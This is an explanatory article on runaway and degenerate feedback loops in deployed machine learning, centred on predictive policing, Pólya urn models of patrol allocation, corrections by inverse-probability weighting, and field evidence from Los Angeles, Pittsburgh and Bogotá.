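# Runaway and degenerate feedback loops in deployed machine learning systems

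## How a model comes to shape its own training data

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions affect the data it later receives or learns from. Such loops arise in lending, hiring, policing, medicine, advertising and online recommendation, wherever an organisation acts on a model's predictions and then treats the results as new data. Some loops are harmless, and some correct mistakes. Others preserve or enlarge an early error, and the people who run the system may not notice because the data they would check it against come from the same loop.

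A machine learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer works out from examples. In training, the computer fits the rule to past cases with recorded outcomes. In deployment, an organisation uses the model on new cases. Because the world changes, many organisations later retrain the model, which means fitting it again on data gathered since deployment. Most of the problems arise during retraining.

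### An inspector and two restaurants

Suppose a town has one food inspector and two restaurants, A and B. Each restaurant breaks a hygiene rule on half of all days. Last year the inspector visited each one 20 times and happened to find 12 breaches at A and 8 at B. This year a model sends the inspector each day to the restaurant with more breaches on record, and the inspector records only what the visit turns up.

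The model picks A every day. After 100 days, A has about 62 recorded breaches and B still has 8. A's share of the record has risen from 60% to about 89%, while its true share is 50%. Every entry is correct, but B's count would still be 8 even if it had broken a rule every day, because the model never picked it.

An obvious fix is to compare breaches per visit instead of raw counts. A's rate then drifts from 60% down to the true 50%, but B's stays at 40% because nobody visits B to update it, and nobody will unless A has an unusually clean run. If last year's record had made B look dirtier than it was, inspectors would have gone there and corrected the figure. So even this better rule doesn't correct the record of a restaurant that wrongly looks clean. Correcting it requires exploration, which means deliberately choosing some options that look less promising in order to learn about them, such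 as visiting B occasionally.

### Open and closed loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) describes such cases in terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. In an open-loop system, information flows only from inputs to outputs, while in a closed-loop system the output returns as an input to one or more of the system's own components.

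Retraining creates a feedback loop only when the model's output affects the data it is retrained on. A model that forecasts rain can retrain every night on the day's rainfall and remain an open-loop system, because its forecasts don't affect how much rain falls. The inspector's system is closed-loop because the choice of restaurant determines which inspection records exist.

### The engineers' version of the problem

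Much of the early concern came from people running large web services. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studied the system that placed advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine. In its basic form, the system multiplied each advertiser's bid by a model's estimate of the chance of a click, then used the resulting scores to decide which advertisements to show and where. The clicks became training data for later models. Users who saw irrelevant advertisements also learned to ignore advertisements or go elsewhere, and advertisers adjusted their bids to the returns they saw. These effects were slower, because each page contributed very little to them, and their total became measurable only after some weeks.

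Records from a running system of this kind are hard to interpret. In a sample of 4,000 result pages, users clicked the second advertisement more often when the model had rated the top one highly (7.5% against 6.2%). When Bottou and colleagues separated the pages by the model's rating of the second advertisement, the relation reversed, both where that rating was low (4.8% against 5.1%) and where it was high (15.6% against 18.1%). This is probably because people who are shopping click more on everything, and the model's ratings already reflected who was shopping. Bottou and colleagues propose varying the system's settings slightly at random while it runs, then reweighting the results to estimate how other settings would have performed. But these estimates usually rely on the assumption that each page has no effect on later ones, which they consider only partly true.

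*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, lists feedback loops among the maintenance problems that quickly built systems accumulate. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Some randomisation helps, as does keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them, so a change to either affects what users click on in both. The systems can also belong to different companies. A fault in one investment firm's stock-market model can move prices that a rival's model then uses as input. Sculley and colleagues consider hidden loops more difficult than direct ones, and all loops harder to detect when they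 act gradually.

### Five places where a decision can re-enter

Direct and hidden loops differ in how visible they are to an engineer. Pagan and colleagues instead classify loops by which step of the process the decision changes.

In their account, the system assesses a person drawn from a wider population. That person has a real trait, θ, such as the ability to repay a loan, which nobody observes directly. The lender sees features x, such as a credit score, and later an outcome y, such as repayment. A learned function f turns the features into a prediction, ŷ = f(x), and a decision rule turns the prediction into a decision d, typically "accept" when ŷ reaches some threshold. The pair (x, y) may then join the data for the next round of training. The decision can in turn affect any of these steps except the calculation of ŷ.

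| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Voice assistants misunderstand non-native speakers, who stop using them, so later training data contain fewer such voices. |
| Individual | The real trait θ | A news recommender's choice of articles shifts a reader's political opinions. |
| Feature | The observed features x | A recommender uses viewing time as an input, and viewing time depends on what it showed earlier. |
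| Model | Which pairs (x, y) enter the training data | An employer finds out how well candidates work only if it hires them. |
| Outcome | The outcome y, before anyone records it | A prominent place on the page brings a video extra clicks from people whose interest in it has not changed. |

The inspector's loop, the loop in police patrols, and the problem of selective labels in lending are all model loops. Police officers record crime in the places they visit, and only accepted loan applicants have a repayment record.

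Individual and feature loops are the hardest to tell apart. If a college publishes its admission rule, an applicant may respond by becoming better prepared, which changes θ (an individual loop), or by drilling for the entrance test, which changes only x (a feature loop). Pagan and colleagues call such strategic responses adversarial feedback loops, and note that many papers assume a change in θ while meaning only a change in x.

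A single lending system can contain all five types of feedback loop. A loan may change a borrower's real creditworthiness (individual). Repayment raises the credit score and default lowers it (feature). A high interest rate, charged because the model predicted a high risk, makes default more likely (outcome). The lender gets repayment data only from the applicants it accepted (model), and people from groups with many refusals may stop applying (sampling). Fixing one loop can leave the others in place. For example, lending to a few applicants who look risky would fill gaps in the training data but would not prevent defaults caused by high interest rates.

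The classification is based on a literature review that leans strongly towards fairness research. The first version covered 24 papers, only one of which described an outcome loop. The published version, reprinted in Baumann (2025), *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, covers 27. The five types account for every case the review found, though the paper notes that finer divisions are possible.

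### Distinctions that are easy to lose

Biased starting data and a loop that adds bias are separate faults, and either can occur without the other. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run the groups began almost equal in size, at 496 and 504, but the first was on average more interested in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and the larger a group was, the more likely a newcomer was to belong to it. After 10,000 steps the second group had shrunk to 89 users. In another run the data were biased from the start, with the system underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loop kept adding accurate new information to the features, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. These simple simulations show that both outcomes are possible, but they don't measure how often either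 occurs.

Feedback loops can reduce error, and a loop that could do damage may stay within bounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises repeated language-model training, even when text from earlier models is abundant.

Predictions can also change the events they concern, making themselves more or less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples. A prediction that a patient will probably die can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital can be self-defeating, because staff may respond by arranging follow-up care that prevents the return. An evaluator who looks only at the records would rate the first model as accurate and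 the second as poor, although the second did what the hospital wanted.

The word "positive" causes trouble of its own. In systems theory a positive loop is a reinforcing one, which amplifies whatever enters it, and a negative loop is a balancing one, which dampens it. Other writers use the same words for good and bad results, so that a loop driving up reoffending becomes "negative" even though it is reinforcing. A small model makes the technical sense clear. Let e be the error in some estimate, and let each round of retraining add g times the current error:

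e(next) = (1 + g) × e(now)

With g = 0.1 the loop is reinforcing, and the error grows about 2.6-fold in ten rounds. With g = −0.5 the loop is balancing, and the error halves each round. A balancing loop can still be unstable. With g = −2.5, each correction overshoots so far that the error changes sign and grows by half in size every round. The error in a reinforcing loop doesn't always grow without end, because many real quantities have a ceiling. The share of recorded breaches at restaurant A, for example, cannot exceed 100%.

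Usage of "runaway" and "degenerate" varies, but it helps to distinguish them. A runaway loop moves decisions or estimates further and further from the true quantity, often to an extreme. A degenerate loop ends in a collapsed state, such as one where only a few items are ever shown. The inspector who goes by raw counts has both problems, because A's share of the record climbs away from 50% and all visits end up going to A. The inspector who compares rates has only a degenerate loop, because B never gets another visit but no estimate runs away, and A's becomes more accurate.

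### Shifts in the data

A feedback loop causes distributional shift, a change over time in the data a model receives. One form is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs P(x) changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. Another form is concept shift, in which P(y | x) itself changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from radiology, where after 2020 certain cloudy patterns on a chest X-ray that doctors had once labelled bacterial pneumonia might instead count as COVID-19 pneumonia.

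Most research on distributional shift deals with causes outside the model, such as the pandemic. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish these from shifts that a deployed model causes. A system for sorting emergency patients may change who arrives at the hospital and when, which is covariate shift. Successful follow-up care changes how often patients with a given history return, which is concept shift. A shift caused by the algorithm's own predictions or behaviour is called auto-induced distributional shift.

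Both forms can come from one decision rule. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter in the online edition of the same textbook, describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. The lender starts approving everyone in Oxfords. Once applicants hear of this, more of them wear Oxfords, so the inputs shift. Those who switched shoes are no better able to repay than before, so the link between shoes and repayment also weakens.

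## Why patrol data can send police back to the same places

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where police officers go or whom they watch. When the forecasts concern places, the loop resembles the food inspector's, with patrols in place of inspections and recorded crimes in place of breaches. Unlike the inspector's records, a police database contains both discovered incidents, which officers recorded because they were present, and reported incidents, which came from the public. Patrols directly affect only the discovered incidents, so the strength of the loop depends heavily on their share of the data.

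### Drug crime in Oakland

An early and influential demonstration came from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). Showing that police records misrepresent crime requires another measure of crime, and most offences have no good local one. Lum and Isaac chose drug offences because health surveys include questions about drug use. They combined answers from the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, California (an artificial list of residents that matches the real population's make-up) to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid over the city.

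The estimate showed drug users living all over the city, roughly in line with population density. But in the police records, drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran a forecasting algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm came from PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software and one of the few to publish its method. The news outlet The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force.

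### The PredPol formula

The published formula appears in Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. It comes from earthquake research, where one shock raises the chance of aftershocks for a while. The software divides a police district into boxes of 150 by 150 metres. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

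where the sum runs over every recorded crime in that box before t, and tᵢ is the time of the i-th such crime.

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate, which is high if the box had many recorded crimes over the past 365 days. Each recorded crime also temporarily raises the expected rate. The average number of further crimes that one crime sets off is θ, and ω is how fast the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary recorded today raises the expected rate by 0.02 crimes a day. This increase halves about every seven days and adds up to 0.2 of a crime.

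The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the records by repeating two steps until the estimates settle. It calculates how likely each crime is to be a background event or an aftershock of an earlier crime, then uses those probabilities to update the estimates. In the trials that Mohler and colleagues describe, it did this at 4 a.m. every day, ranked the boxes, and showed the top 20 on a map for patrol officers.

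The formula doesn't account for where officers have been. A box may have few recorded crimes because few happen there or because nobody patrols it, and the forecast is the same in both cases. Earthquake researchers don't have this problem, because seismographs register earthquakes wherever they happen. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) contrasts this with policing, where the measurement of crime depends on where a limited number of officers are placed.

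### What the simulation found

In Oakland, the algorithm mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in police records. Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

This part of the study shows a bias in the starting data carrying through to the forecasts. It involves no feedback, because the simulated patrols did not change the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm had sent a patrol, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the higher predicted rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then kept growing, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

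The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what the algorithm would do if patrols turned up that much additional crime, but doesn't show that they do. The feedback was also fairly mild because Oakland's real records kept arriving from every part of the city, including squares where the algorithm never sent anyone.

### Replies to the critics

PredPol and critics of the study said that the company's software did not forecast drug crime. Lum responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked. Lum said the study used drug crime because independent figures on drug use exist, and that any reasonable model trained on the same uncorrected records would have made similar predictions. Lum also noted that the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, had just asked entrants in a forecasting contest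 to predict drug crime. Isaac (2018) adds in *Human in the Loop* that a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police in emails from 2012 and 2013 that drug crime was among the offences the company predicted.

These replies show that police might well use such software for drug crime, but not that the loop would be as strong for burglary or car theft. Police usually find drug offences by looking for them, whereas they usually hear about burglaries from the victims. So the objection gives some reason to doubt the likely size of the effect, but not the mechanism.

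Another objection was that PredPol trains on crime reports, while the study used arrests. HRDAG said the article had simplified its description of the data, which also included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

Critics also called the baseline unfair because it placed drug crime where drug users live, and people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the incidents in the police data concerned possession rather than dealing. Some of the remaining third or so may have clustered on particular streets, so part of the difference between the two maps could be real. Lum's better answer is that the feedback result doesn't depend on the baseline. Even if the records began as a perfect sample of crime, extra discoveries in patrolled places would make them unrepresentative.

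### An urn in place of a city

A simulation of one city cannot show which features of the loop are essential. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

In a model by Ensign and colleagues, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. When the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. An area's chance of a patrol therefore equals its share of recorded crime. Ensign and colleagues define the aim as giving each area patrols in proportion to its share of actual crime.

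This rule is less extreme than the one that sent the inspector only to the restaurant with more recorded breaches, because police keep visiting both neighbourhoods. One might therefore expect the record to become more accurate over time.

Suppose first that all the data are discovered incidents, and that a visit to either area has the same chance of finding a crime. Let x be A's share of the N balls in the urn. The next ball to go in is red with probability x. On average, then, the number of red balls rises from xN to xN + x, while the total rises to N + 1. The new expected share is

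(xN + x) / (N + 1) = x

The average change is zero for any value of x. If A has 60% of the recorded crime, that share does not tend to fall towards the true 50%.

Luck still moves the share, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles. If the urn starts with a red balls and b black balls, the final share of red balls is a random draw from the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1)(1−x)^(b−1). Its mean is m = a/(a + b) and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)). The crime rate affects only how long the share takes to settle, not the distribution of its final value.

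Ensign and colleagues set the model's starting counts to 609 and 379, the numbers of recorded incidents in the two Oakland areas with the most. If crime in these areas were actually equal, the first area's long-run share of patrols would have a mean of about 0.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.015. The correct share, 0.50, is more than seven standard deviations below that mean, so the model would almost never reach it.

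A short record gives a less predictable result. With the restaurants' starting counts of 12 and 8, the mean is 0.60 but the standard deviation is 0.11, and with one ball of each colour every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Collecting a longer biased record before switching on the system makes the outcome more predictable but no more accurate. Giving new incidents extra weight does not help either. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) gives the rule that if each draw adds k balls instead of one, both Beta parameters are divided by k. If every new Oakland incident counted as ten old ones, the mean would stay at 0.62 and the standard deviation would rise to about 0.05.

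### When one area has slightly more crime

Now let a visit find a crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B. Red balls go in at an average rate of λ_A x per day, and each one raises A's share by about (1 − x)/N. Black balls go in at a rate of λ_B(1 − x), and each one lowers A's share by about x/N. The average daily change in x is therefore about

(λ_A − λ_B) x(1 − x) / N

If A has more crime, this is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so the share keeps rising and does not stop at the correct value.

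The proof that one area's share of patrols tends to 100% relies on Renlund (2010), *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, which studies the average change, or drift, in the share of each colour in a wide class of urns. The share always settles at a point where the drift is zero. Apart from special cases such as equal rates, where the drift is zero everywhere, that point must also be stable, meaning that the share returns to it after a small displacement. In the patrol urn, the drift is zero only at 0 and 1, and only the value that favours the area with more crime is stable. If visits find crime 11% of the time in one area and 10% of the time in the other, the first area receives 100% of the patrols in the long run, although it has only 52.4% of the crime.

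### How long the runaway takes

The long-run limit does not show how quickly the urn approaches it, and that speed matters a great deal here. The numbers of balls of each colour grow like bank balances with different interest rates. By the time the balls for the 11% area have multiplied by some factor M, those for the 10% area have multiplied by only about M^(10/11), so the ratio between them has changed by a factor of about M^(1/11). Janson proves a power law of this kind, with an additional random factor that depends mostly on luck in the early draws.

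The table shows what this implies for an urn that starts with equal numbers and follows its average path.

| Patrol split | Ratio of balls | Growth needed in the leading colour |
|---|---|---|
| 52.4 : 47.6 (correct) | 1.1 | about 2.9 times |
| 60 : 40 | 1.5 | about 86 times |
| 67 : 33 | 2 | 2,048 times |
| 95 : 5 | 19 | 19^11, or about 116 trillion times |

With rates of 10% and 11%, reaching a two-to-one split takes about 7,900 years if each area starts with 100 records and the officer makes one visit a day. This figure is calculated from the model and is not a finding about any police force. For rates this close, the 100% limit is mathematically correct but irrelevant in practice, as long as the urn keeps every ball.

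Real systems don't keep every record. The version of PredPol in the published trials used only the past 365 days of data and gave recent crimes more weight. To imitate this limited memory, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball from the urn with a probability of 1% after every round. They knew of no exact theory for this version, so they simulated it 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each. They used estimated rates of 3.69 drug-use incidents per day in the first Oakland area and 2.82 in the second, so the correct share of patrols for the first area was 56.7%. When the data contained only discovered incidents, the simulations converged to sending every patrol to the first area.

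Forgetting speeds up the loop because the urn stops growing. Once the number of balls added each day matches the number lost, new records stop losing influence, and the leading area's advantage grows by a roughly constant percentage per day. On the average path from 609 and 379 balls, the first area's share after 1,000 days is about 94% with a 1% daily loss and about 70% with full memory. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without the loss of balls. That fits the direction of the drift, but on this calculation the share with full memory would still be far from 100% after 1,000 days.

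Forgetting also makes the outcome depend more on chance. With discovery rates of 10% and 11% and a 1% daily loss, the urn levels off at only about ten balls. A few unlucky months can then remove one colour completely, and after that the model never sends the officer to that area again, even though it could easily be the one with more crime.

The simulations also paired the first area with a randomly chosen one that had only seven incidents on record. The ratio of recorded incidents therefore started at 87 to 1, although the estimated daily rates were 3.69 and 2.36, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first area. The model was already close to sending all patrols there at the start, so a feedback loop could add little to the imbalance.

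### Adding reports from residents

So far the urn has contained only discovered incidents. Now suppose that residents report crimes in both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. Let w_d be the weight of discovered incidents and w_r the weight of reported ones, with w_d + w_r = 1. Ensign and colleagues assume that both kinds of incident occur at the true crime rates. The drift in A's share is then

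f(x) = w_r[λ_A − (λ_A + λ_B)x] + w_d(λ_A − λ_B)x(1 − x)

The part from reports pulls x towards the correct share from either side and is zero there. The part from discoveries still pushes x towards the area with more crime. The share settles where the two parts cancel out.

With the Oakland rates and equal weights, setting f(x) to zero and doubling both sides gives

3.69 − 6.51x + 0.87x(1 − x) = 0

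which rearranges to 0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.599. The first area therefore ends up with 59.9% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. For the randomly chosen area the same method gives 65.9% against a correct 61.0%, because the difference in crime rates is larger.

Changing the weights in the same equation shows how much depends on the mix.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run patrol share of the first area |
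|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 99% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues conclude that reported incidents can weaken runaway feedback but cannot remove it. That is right within their model, but an error of three percentage points is a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one place. With even a moderate flow of accurate reports, the loop settles at a stable allocation of patrols that is somewhat wrong. The allocation becomes extreme only when nearly all the data come from patrols. The Oakland study's choice of drug crime therefore matters. For burglary, where most records begin with a call from the victim, Ensign and colleagues' model predicts a small distortion.

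### Discarding records to correct the loop

The original urn is flawed because an area contributes records in proportion to its crime rate multiplied by its number of visits. Ensign and colleagues remove the effect of the visits by drawing a second ball after the officer discovers a crime, and adding the new record only if that ball differs in colour from the first.

Suppose A receives 90% of patrols and B receives 10%, and a visit to either finds a crime 10% of the time. Over 1,000 days, the officer visits A 900 times and finds 90 crimes, and visits B 100 times and finds 10. A crime record goes into the urn only if the second ball drawn has the other colour. This happens 10% of the time for A and 90% of the time for B, so 9 of A's 90 records and 9 of B's 10 records go in, matching the equal crime rates.

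In general, A gains balls at a rate of λ_A x(1 − x) and B at a rate of λ_B(1 − x)x. The factor x(1 − x) is common to both, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however lopsided the patrols are. The drift becomes

x(1 − x)[λ_A − (λ_A + λ_B)x]

and the only stable point is the correct share, λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B).

This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, which statisticians use when some members of a population are more likely than others to enter a sample. It weights each observation by one divided by its chance of being included. In the example, each crime found in A would get a weight of 1/0.9 and each crime found in B a weight of 1/0.1. The 90 crimes in A and the 10 in B would then both count as 100, the number that 1,000 visits to either area would have found. The urn correction uses the same proportions but keeps or drops whole records instead of weighting them. Ensign and colleagues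 link the correction to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a survey method from 1952.

In the example, discarding records leaves only 18 of 100 discovered crimes, and it would leave about 2 in 100 if patrols were split 99 to 1. Weighting keeps all the data, but a single crime in a rarely visited area can then change the estimate sharply. Both methods are limited by how little information there is about places where officers seldom go.

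When the data also include reports from residents, only the discovered incidents should go through the filter, since patrols did not determine which crimes residents reported. A then gains balls at a rate of λ_A[w_d x(1 − x) + w_r] and B at λ_B times the same bracket, so the ratio is again correct. Ensign and colleagues also give full weight to reports from whichever area the officer did not visit. By the model's arithmetic, combining this step with the filter overcorrects slightly. With the Oakland rates and equal weights, the share would settle at about 55% instead of 56.7%. Their simulations appeared to converge to the correct share, but a difference of that size is easy to miss in noisy runs.

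### The correction applied to PredPol

The filter works on the data before they reach the forecasting software, so police could use it without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter with the PredPol implementation from the Oakland study. On each simulated day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted rates r_A and r_B for two areas. The simulated police went to A with probability r_A/(r_A + r_B) and otherwise to B. Incidents they discovered in A entered the training data with probability r_B/(r_A + r_B), and those they discovered in B with probability r_A/(r_A + r_B).

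Each version ran 300 times for one simulated year. Without the filter, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct value. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value. When the data included reports from residents, uncorrected PredPol still appeared vulnerable to the loop, and the corrected version again appeared to approach the correct share.

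These results support the correction better than they support the urn's most extreme prediction. Uncorrected PredPol did not rise steadily to 100% in every run. Its forecasts were unstable, and runs with the same underlying crime could end up far apart, which is closer to the random lock-in of the equal-rates urn.

The simulated patrol rule also differed from the one in PredPol's published trials. The simulation chose between two areas by coin toss, so both had some chance of a visit. In the trials, police sent directed patrols only to the top 20 boxes on a list. The correction would have to weight a crime in any other box by one divided by zero, which is undefined. It can therefore compensate for too few visits to a place only if there are some visits to begin with. Getting data from the low-ranked boxes would take exploration, which means deliberately sending some patrols there.

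### What the correction takes for granted

The correction also makes the generous assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in A record twice as many incidents per visit as officers in B, although crime is equal, the corrected urn settles at 67% for A. This is because the correction only removes the effect of how often officers visit, so differences in how they behave once they arrive still affect the result. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work without this assumption.

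The same problem affects reports from residents. Isaac reviews research showing that residents report only some crimes and that policing affects how many they report. In surveys of American crime victims between 1973 and 2005, victims had reported about 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and male and non-white victims were less likely to report. A study of 26 large American cities found that a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Distrust of the police can also reduce reporting. After police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls. If patrols change how willing people are to call the police, reported incidents also become part of the feedback loop, and the urn model's pull towards the correct share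 is no longer reliable.

The urn model also assumes that crime rates are fixed. Patrols may deter crime, which the field trials of PredPol were designed to test. If they do, officers would have fewer incidents to discover, which would counteract the loop. Crime can also move for reasons unrelated to policing. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, bias grew in most scenarios, but not where the pattern of recorded crime changed enough to redirect the patrols.

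## What has been observed in predictive policing

Lum and Isaac's simulation and the urn model show how patrols could distort the crime records used to make later forecasts. Showing that this happens in a real police department is harder, because researchers would have to follow patrols, crime records and forecasts together for many months, and police forces rarely release data on where their officers went. Each field study so far covers only part of the cycle, and some of the best-known results concern biased data without feedback.

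### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 boxes to visit when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from PredPol's algorithm or from a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. Both methods targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Mohler and colleagues had already used this trial to measure the effect on crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used it to compare arrests under the two methods.

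The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division were also about the same on both kinds of day, or slightly lower on algorithm days. However, officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower.

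| Division | Analyst days | Algorithm days | Arrests per crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per crime, algorithm's boxes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 62 | 14.9% | 8.5% | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 82 | 70 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 0.34 |
| Southwest | 117 | 117 | 10.3% | 10.7% | 0.75 |

These ratios need careful interpretation because the crime count includes every kind of recorded offence. If officers discovered some offences while patrolling a box, their presence raised both arrests and recorded crimes, and the ratio could stay level.

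In the trial, Brantingham and colleagues found no sign that the algorithm's maps changed the ethnic mix of arrests compared with the analysts' maps. They acknowledge that the trial cannot determine whether arrests were fair under either method. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

The researchers had an interest in the outcome. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, names Mohler as a cofounder of PredPol, and The Markup attributes the arrest study to the company's founders. Random assignment limits how much that interest could have affected the comparison, but the researchers' interest could still have influenced what they chose to compare.

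### Why alternating days hide a slow loop

A feedback loop works through records that build up over time, and in Los Angeles the algorithm and the analyst could both draw on the same records. If patrols added one recorded incident to a certain box on every algorithm day, then after 100 days, half of them algorithm days, the box would have 50 extra incidents on record. On day 101, the algorithm and the analyst might both choose the box because of those incidents. A comparison of algorithm days with analyst days would then show no difference, even though earlier patrols had redirected later ones.

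The trial was also short for this purpose. Each forecast used a year of records, but the longest of the three runs lasted 239 days, so even the final forecasts relied partly on records from before the trial.

A loop was less likely in any case because the algorithm used reports of property crime, most of which come from victims, and not arrests. The extra arrests in its boxes therefore could not directly send officers back there, as they could have if the software had trained on arrests. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a loop might form around places where residents often call the police, and they are more pessimistic about forecasts that use arrests or offences that officers have discretion to pursue.

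### What a patrol does to the records

There is better evidence on whether sending police to a place changes the crimes recorded there, which is one part of the cycle. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the offences PredPol used, which changed the boxes officers received. The software kept generating the old boxes but did not show them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had received with similar ones they had not.

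Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes on each day shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Calls about gunfire rose by 0.5 to 0.6, compared with an average of about 0.5. Traffic incidents rose by about 0.8, compared with an average of 1.7, though this increase was only marginally significant.

The direction of the loop depends on whether a patrol adds incidents to PredPol's training data or prevents them. Calls about gunfire were part of the data in this jurisdiction, so the rise in these calls would make another patrol more likely (a reinforcing effect). The fall in property and violent crime was about five times as large and would make another patrol less likely (a balancing effect). The overall effect was therefore probably balancing, although the offences Jabri measured do not exactly match those in the training data.

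The training data did not include traffic incidents. Including them would have pushed the feedback in the opposite direction, and Jabri concludes that the direction of feedback depends on which crime types police put into the software. The study had no records of where patrol cars went, and it did not examine whether the changed records affected later forecasts.

A system can also widen racial gaps without a reinforcing loop. In the boxes that officers received and those next to them, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while those of Black people did not.

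In a trial in Pittsburgh, officers made four arrests during 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The forecasts used emergency calls and selected offences, and left out arrests and drug offences, according to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020). Officers may have recorded incidents without arresting anyone, but a feedback loop that depended on arrests would have had almost no new data from these patrols.

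### Uneven reporting in Bogotá

If most of the data come from victims, the accuracy of the forecasts depends on how evenly victims report crimes. Akpinar and colleagues examined this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. They took crime and reporting rates for 19 districts from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents. The share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

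Researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match a survey, then removed some of them according to the rate at which crimes went unreported in each district. They trained one model similar to PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported crimes. Each day, each model selected 50 squares, one kilometre on a side, as hot spots.

With complete data, the model gave each district about the right number of hot spots. With reported crimes only, it gave the district of Usaquén 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Usaquén had the highest crime rate in the survey, with 18% of residents victimized in half a year, but the lowest reporting rate. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, received 126.1% of the hot spots it should have had. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the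 model would select it.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the correct figure, but the model often chose the wrong squares within those districts. The correction scales up every square in a district equally, although by chance a larger share of crimes went unreported in some squares than in others.

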